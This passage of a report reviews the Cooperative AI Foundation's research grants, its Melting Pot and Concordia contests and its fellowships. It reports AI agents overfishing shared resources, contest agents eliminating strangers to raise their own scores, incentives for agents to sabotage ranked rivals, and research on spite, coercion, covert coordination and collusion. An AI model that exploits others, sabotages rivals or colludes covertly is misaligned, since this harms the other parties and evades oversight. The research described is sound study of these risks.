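Kleiman-Weiner's grant is for studying how norms emerge among self-interested agents. Its main example of a test is GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues, including Kleiman-Weiner, introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). The paper lists CAIF among its funders.

Five language-model agents (AI systems built on a language model that take actions as well as producing text) share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The catches then become public, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends. A group survives if it can keep fishing for 12 months.

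If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the group catches 50, and the remaining 50 double back to 100. The agents can repeat this indefinitely, and each has 120 tons after a year. If each takes 12, the group catches 60 and the stock recovers only to 80. In the second month it falls to 20 and recovers to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons, but only 40 are left, so they empty the lake. Each agent ends the year with about 32 tons, so taking a fifth too much each month reduces its yearly catch by nearly three quarters.

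In 2024 most models did far worse than that. Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, using the lake and two equivalent stories about a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o survived in 53.3% of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Most of the smaller models never survived, typically exhausting the resource in the first month.

The researchers attribute this mainly to poor foresight. Models that could work out the sustainable catch in separate tests also kept their resource going longer. When the researchers removed the agents' conversations, overuse rose by 22%. Adding one sentence to each agent's memory, about what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount, prolonged survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues present this as a form of moral reasoning, in which people ask "what if everybody did that?" But the sentence also contained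 the sustainable amount, so the agents no longer had to calculate it, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of this help from that of the moral prompt.

Cooperation was also fragile. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four agents that had been fishing sustainably, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

Newer models do better, though the comparison is loose. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran eight models from 2025 and 2026 on a variant where an agent starves and drops out if it cannot obtain 7 units of fish a round. With a well-stocked lake, the fishery lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs, including some where agents had starved and so eased the pressure on the lake. All five agents survived in 52.5% of runs. This rose to 75% when they could also write and vote on binding laws, but the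 improvement was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of tests. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed all five agents, the fishery lasted in only 20% of runs without laws and 25% with them. Stronger models were already available, so these results don't show the best that AI systems can do.

### Negotiation, spite and coercion

GovSim tests whether a group can preserve a shared resource. Jaques and Levine's grant, one of CAIF's largest, funds a benchmark that uses conversations between language models and people to test negotiation, deception, moral reasoning and the ability to model others. Part of the purpose is defensive, since knowing how well a model can deceive or coerce people helps them guard against it.

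Wellman and Chakraborty want to standardise how researchers measure cooperativeness, and to judge agents by outcomes. On the server, an agent that always paces shows good intentions, but one that proposes a timetable, so that both agents can work at full speed at different hours, may do more for both companies. Scoring outcomes would credit the second agent for this benefit, which scoring intentions could miss. But outcomes also depend on the partner, so an agent's score will vary with the partners that the testers choose.

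Two newer grants are about harmful traits. Taylor is studying how a model might become spiteful, meaning that it aims to make others worse off. Developers usually train a model on text first and then with rewards, and the same rewards may fit several goals. For instance, a model rewarded for winning a competitive game could learn the goal of scoring points or the goal of making its opponent lose. Taylor is investigating whether more examples of spiteful behaviour in the training data make a model more likely to learn the spiteful goal during the reward stage. If so, developers could reduce the danger by changing the data.

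Hatz, a peace researcher, is looking for practical ways to measure coercive capabilities and model the risks at different levels. Threats and promises use some of the same abilities, so a test that counts all of these abilities as dangerous would also penalise agents that can keep an agreement.

### Helping people to agree

Procaccia's project is about how an AI system can serve a group of people instead of one person. The system infers each person's preferences from their behavior, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. It then has to combine these preferences into one policy, a rule for what to do in each situation.

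The obvious method is to score each policy for each person and add up the scores. But behaviour reveals which options a person prefers, not how strongly they feel compared with someone else. If all of Ann's scores were ten times higher, she would behave in exactly the same way. In this invented example, three people have scores for three policies:

| | Policy X | Policy Y | Policy Z |
|---|---|---|---|
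| Ann | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cara | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum | 7 | **9** | 6 |
| Sum if Ann's scores are ten times higher | **43** | 36 | 15 |
| Product | 8 | **27** | 4 |
| Product if Ann's scores are ten times higher | 80 | **270** | 40 |
| Points from rankings (2 for first place, 1 for second) | 3 | **4** | 2 |

Adding the scores makes Y win on the original scale and X win on the other, although nobody's wishes have changed. Procaccia studies two methods that avoid this problem. Nash welfare multiplies the scores, so changing Ann's scale multiplies every policy's total by the same amount and Y still wins. Voting uses only each person's ranking of the policies, which a change of scale cannot affect.

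Both methods have drawbacks. Voting discards what the system learned about how strongly people feel, so a person who barely prefers Y to X counts the same as one who dreads X. Nash welfare still needs a meaningful zero for each person, because adding the same number to all of Ann's scores can change the winner. Real systems also have far more than three possible policies, and the project includes a study of whether a computer can carry out the methods in a reasonable time. Procaccia also planned to have people assess the resulting behaviour.

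Doshi-Velez's project at Harvard is about negotiators in humanitarian crises, who must often win over several parties in turn while pursuing several goals. Classic models of coalition building are designed to find the best final coalition and include little about how it forms over many rounds. Her team plans to use multi-agent reinforcement learning to find strategies for building coalitions step by step, and language models to extract important facts from unstructured case files. They will then test the combined tool with lay users in invented scenarios and with teams of frontline negotiators.

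The trial with negotiators matters most, because experienced people may already know what the tool suggests or see why it would fail. The trial will be hard to evaluate because no one can replay a real crisis without the tool, so the researchers will probably have to rely on exercises or the negotiators' own judgement.

### From small games to deployed agents

Most of these findings about AI agents come from games with a few players and fixed rules. Piatti and colleagues accept that real shared resources are much more complicated than their simulated lake, but argue that simple scenarios allow more systematic study and were already difficult for the models of 2024. This argument supports drawing conclusions from the agents' failures more than from their successes. An agent that cannot share a lake after learning all the rules is unlikely to manage a market where it has to discover them, but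 an agent that can share the lake may still fail in the market.

Another problem is that small changes in wording can greatly change the results. In one of Rehm's experiments, one sentence of framing raised the share of agents that voted for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Some of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated much less when the researchers described differences instead of similarities. A score from such a game may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model, and each company writes its own prompts in deployment.

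Whether better models will cooperate more is also uncertain. Stronger models did better in GovSim, but Tewolde cites two studies from 2025 in which models built for reasoning cooperated less. One possible explanation for both results is that overfishing ruins an agent's own future catch, so an agent that plans well has a selfish reason to limit its catch. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, it has no selfish reason to cooperate, so better reasoning leads it to defect.

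Many real tasks may not resemble either game. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, point out that sharing a document or unblocking a colleague takes the helper almost no effort. They built a setting in which agents lose nothing by helping and are explicitly told to help, and found that language models could still fail to cooperate. Contracts and reputations would not fix this, because the agents already had no incentive to defect.

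Tewolde plans to test his rules in more complex settings, including markets where agents act over time with incomplete information. He also wants to study who loses out when agents cooperate. Contracts gave the best results in *CoopEval*, but agents could also use them to collude.

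## What have its contests and fellowships achieved?

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has backed two contests, in which anyone could try to build an agent that cooperates with strangers, and several fellowships for people who want to study the problem. Hundreds entered the contests, but researchers learned more from them about how to test for cooperation than about how to produce it. Some fellows have since published in the field, though nobody knows how many would have done so anyway.

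### The Melting Pot Contest

The first contest took place at the 2023 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. CAIF supported it with a grant of $134,175 to Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, and Google DeepMind was the other sponsor. Contestants submitted agents for four simple video-game worlds, and most trained them by multi-agent reinforcement learning. The agents could practise in these worlds without limit, but the organisers tested them with bots that they had built and kept hidden.

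In one world, Clean Up, seven players share a river and an orchard. Players earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only while the river is clean. Cleaning it earns nothing, so each player does better if someone else cleans. In one scenario, a contestant's agents join a group of bots that clean only once others do, so an agent that starts cleaning can get the bots to clean too. In another, the contestant's agents are in the majority and have to keep the river clean even though the visiting bots never help.

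The Cooperative AI Foundation counted 672 submissions from 117 teams, which competed for $10,000 in prizes. An entry's score was the average reward of the contestant's own agents, rescaled so that 0 matched the worst of the organisers' baselines and 1 matched the best. For example, if the worst baseline earned 20 apples per agent and the best earned 100, an entry that earned 108 would score 1.1. Of the 23 teams in the final evaluation, eight scored above 1.

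Those eight had not necessarily built cooperative agents. The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", but the score left out the strangers' rewards. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) found in *Melting Pot Contest* that high-scoring teams often gained their points at the strangers' expense. In a world where players claim territory, two agents from the same entry killed the only stranger and shared the land. If each of the three players had held land worth 10, the two survivors would then hold 15 each. Their average reward would rise by half, though the total would stay the same.

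The winning team wrote a separate set of rules by hand for each world instead of training its agents. In the territory game, its agents opened with a fixed sequence of moves and treated neighbours as strangers if they did not make the same moves. In Clean Up, they lined up along a wall, and then the two nearest the water cleaned while the others ate. Agents that follow rules like these can score highly without any general ability to cooperate, and the rules would not carry over to a fifth world.

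The final's 51 hidden scenarios were also more familiar than they should have been, because contestants had already spent ten days receiving scores on 12 of them and adjusting their agents. Trivedi and colleagues also suspected that the hidden scenarios were too similar to the public ones. They concluded that a future contest should rank entries separately in each world, so that nobody could win by excelling in only a few, and use several measures of welfare.

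*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis by some of the same researchers, supports this. It estimated each entry's abilities by comparing its results across scenarios with different demands. The top entries were more likely to score well where cooperation was not required, and some lower-ranked entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The organisers' most useful lesson was therefore that their score did not measure what they wanted.

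### The Concordia Contest

CAIF organised a second contest for NeurIPS 2024, this time for language-model agents. It used Concordia, Google DeepMind's software for simulating worlds in text. As in a tabletop role-playing game, agents describe their intended actions in ordinary words, and a language model acting as game master determines what happens.

In one of the five worlds, workers choose each day whether to strike. If enough of them strike, the boss raises everyone's wages, but a striker gives up that day's pay, so each would rather work while the others strike. The workers can talk to one another between decisions. The other four are about friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show.

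Every entry ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, so that richer teams could not buy an advantage. Contestants wrote the code around the model that gave an agent its memory and determined how it made decisions. They did not know the final scenarios or their agents' partners. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains that others shared. They ranked the entries by Elo rating, which is used in chess and turns pairwise results into a single number. The five best entries then played one another and a baseline called the rational agent.

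The contest drew 878 submissions from 197 participants, most of them trial runs. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 25 teams submitted a final agent. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, 15 did better than the highest baseline, which is a majority of the final agents. Most of their leads were small, however, and only five entries were significantly better than the baseline in a statistical model that allowed for differences between scenarios. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1.

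The final round casts further doubt on the ranking. The entry that led the first stage finished last of the six, behind the baseline, and the entry that had placed fourth won. Success may depend heavily on an agent's partners, or the gaps between the leading entries may have been too small to mean much.

Smith and colleagues also investigated where agents failed. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it required. Five of these requirements each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main ability separating the best entries from the baseline, while the weakest entries were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. A successful strike needs both abilities, because an agent has to persuade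 its colleagues to strike and then deter them from going back to work early.

Some agents also became distracted or lost track of their goals. Smith and colleagues often attribute this to the underlying model, which makes it hard to tell a lack of cooperative skill from general weakness. Several participants reported much higher scores in practice than in the final, a sign that they had fitted their agents too closely to the practice scenarios. There were only 14 hidden scenarios, all in text.

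Gemma 2 9B is also far weaker than current models, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. But Tewolde's tests of recent models showed that stronger models are not necessarily more cooperative.

### When a ranking rewards sabotage

The way a contest picks its winner can also encourage bad behaviour. Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University explains the problem in *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, a July 2026 post from the Cooperative AI Foundation. If organisers rank entrants against each other, an entrant can gain by making a rival do worse, even when this earns its own agent nothing.

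Suppose the two agents on the shared server are the only entrants in a ten-day contest, and each will flood for good once the other has flooded. If both pace throughout, they tie with 30 points each. If agent A floods from the first day, it earns 4 points that day and 1 on each of the other nine, for a total of 13. Agent B earns nothing on the first day and 9 points after that. A wins the contest, but with 17 fewer points than if both had paced.

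With only two entrants, a ranking always turns the game into one of pure conflict. In a larger field, harming a randomly chosen opponent helps less, because that opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. Oesterheld gives the example of an agent that can secretly make its opponent lose 100 points without losing any itself. An entrant rewarded for its own points has no reason to do this, but one trying to climb the ranking does, and would even sacrifice a few points to do so. He guesses that the problem is minor in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where entrants have few ways to hurt others without losing much themselves, and could be greater in complex games.

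To fix this, he proposes dividing the entrants at random into two groups. Agents in group A play only against agents in group B, and the organisers rank each group separately. Agents then never play against their rivals for a place, so they gain nothing from an opponent's losses.

This would make the results less reliable, because in a contest with 40 entrants each agent would meet 20 opponents instead of 39. Spectators might also combine the two rankings and treat the highest scorer as the real winner, which would bring the incentive back. Organisers could prevent this by publishing only the order within each group, but that would hide how close second place came to first.

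The problem is different from the one in Melting Pot, where entrants played against the organisers' bots rather than each other. Agents there exploited strangers because the strangers' welfare did not count. Concordia's final round fits Oesterheld's description because the finalists played against the agents they were ranked against. Splitting the field would be least practical in that round, since with five finalists each agent would meet only two or three others.

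### The PhD Fellowship

CAIF launched a fellowship for current and future doctoral students in autumn 2024. Fellows receive yearly budgets for conferences, computing, wellbeing and productivity, according to CAIF's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. They also get travel money for CAIF's events, publicity for their research and a chance to work with its researchers and advisers. The highest-ranked fellows, called scholars, can receive up to $40,000 a year for living expenses for up to three years.

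The Cooperative AI Foundation received 150 applications for the first cohort, according to its 2024 accounts, and judged 30% of them relevant and of high quality. It offered 16 places, eight to scholars with full funding and eight to "affiliates", who receive the other benefits. The foundation recorded a cost of £278,142, or about $350,000. If the first scholars had the same terms as later ones, their living allowances of $40,000 each would total $320,000 a year, so this sum covers only about one year of support.

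The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* gives a higher figure, 177 applications, for the same cohort. This is probably the final count, because CAIF later described the 240 applications for 2026 as a 35% increase, which matches 177 but not the lower figure. CAIF chose 14 fellows in 2026, so the acceptance rate fell from 9% to 6%, still far higher than the rate of under 1% for research grants in 2024.

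CAIF says its 2026 scholars ranked in the top 1% of applicants. Taken literally, that would be two or three people, compared with eight in the first cohort. The new fellows' projects include a study of the circuits inside models that let agents coordinate covertly, and a testbed with decoy agents that try to draw others into collusion.

Many of the fellows already had links with CAIF. At least six of the first 16 had a supervisor who had received a CAIF research grant, such as Vincent Conitzer or Christian Schroeder de Witt. Another fellow, Chandler Smith, was a research engineer at CAIF and is the lead author of the Concordia paper. CAIF does not let its staff apply for research grants, and it did not explain in its announcement how it handled his application or whether he was a scholar or an affiliate. Outside experts did help assess the candidates. Some overlap is unavoidable in a small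 field, but these links make it less likely that the fellowship drew these students into the subject.

### Fellowships run by others

CAIF also pays for places on programmes that other organisations run. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (2025) describes two of them. CAIF spent $34,147 on two scholars at MATS, a mentoring programme. One of them, Jinyeop Song, developed a way to measure how much power a language-model agent has over its environment, as a step towards detecting agents that seek power. The other, Zora Che, also won a place in the first PhD cohort.

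CAIF supported Aron Vallinder at PIBBSS, which compares intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems. He studied under what conditions populations of language-model agents develop stable norms of cooperation, much as human cultures do.

The newest programme, a three-month fellowship in Cape Town, ended in April 2026. AI Safety South Africa ran it, and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) provided research oversight and some of the funding. According to CAIF's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026), the fellowship accepted about one applicant in 100 and had ten fellows from eight countries. Two of them, Oscar Duys and Joseph Low, built Habermolt, a tool for exploring whether AI agents can draw out people's views and represent them faithfully in a discussion.

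Akash Kundu took part in the Concordia Contest and later became a Cape Town fellow. During the fellowship he worked on cooperation between similar agents, the subject of his 2026 paper with Emanuel Tewolde, a PhD fellow who had also taken part in the contest. CAIF hopes for this kind of progression between its programmes, but two researchers are not enough to show how often it happens.

### How CAIF judges itself

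CAIF published its first Impact Report in March 2025, covering its work to the end of 2024. In her introduction, Tilli mostly lists completed activities, such as the contest, the new fellowship and an online curriculum. The main figures on results come from surveys of people who attended CAIF's events. Of those at the 2024 summer school, 74% said it had increased their motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI. Most respondents at that year's retreat for senior researchers said it had led to new projects or collaborations.

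The summer school had 46 attendees, so 74% is about 34 people if everyone answered. Most had just started a PhD in a related subject or hoped to start one soon, and some might have entered the field without CAIF's help. Others may have been so motivated already that the figure understates how much the school helped them. People also tend to rate an event generously when they have just enjoyed it, especially if the host might fund them. Above all, being motivated at the end of a four-day course does not mean that someone will go on to a career in the field.

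Attendance at the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) summer school rose to more than 65 in 2025, according to CAIF's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*, and was 45 in 2026, according to CAIF's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*. CAIF chooses whom to admit, so these numbers may reflect the size of the venue more than demand.

CAIF acknowledges most of this. Tilli replies that its projects typically take years to have a measurable effect. This is a fair defence of a report on a charity's first three years, but it will weaken with time, and CAIF could already be collecting better evidence. For example, about 45 of the 150 applications for the first PhD fellowship were relevant and high-quality, and CAIF turned down roughly 30 of those. If it tracked both the fellows and these rejected applicants, it could see whether the fellows were more likely to stay in the field. The comparison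 would be imperfect, because CAIF presumably chose the stronger candidates, but CAIF would learn more from it than from a survey of attendees.

CAIF helped to draft the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act. It reports in its 2024 accounts that later drafts included most of its additions on multi-agent risks to the list of risks. This claim is easier for outsiders to check, because anyone can compare the drafts, but it is harder to establish whether companies behave differently as a result.

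In the same accounts, CAIF promised to compare its results with its expectations each year. By October 2026 its blog listed no second foundation-wide impact report, though the Cape Town fellowship had published its own. There appears to be no independent evaluation of the contests or fellowships. NeurIPS accepted the organisers' papers on both contests, so outside reviewers have examined the research, but they were not asked whether the contests were a good use of CAIF's money.
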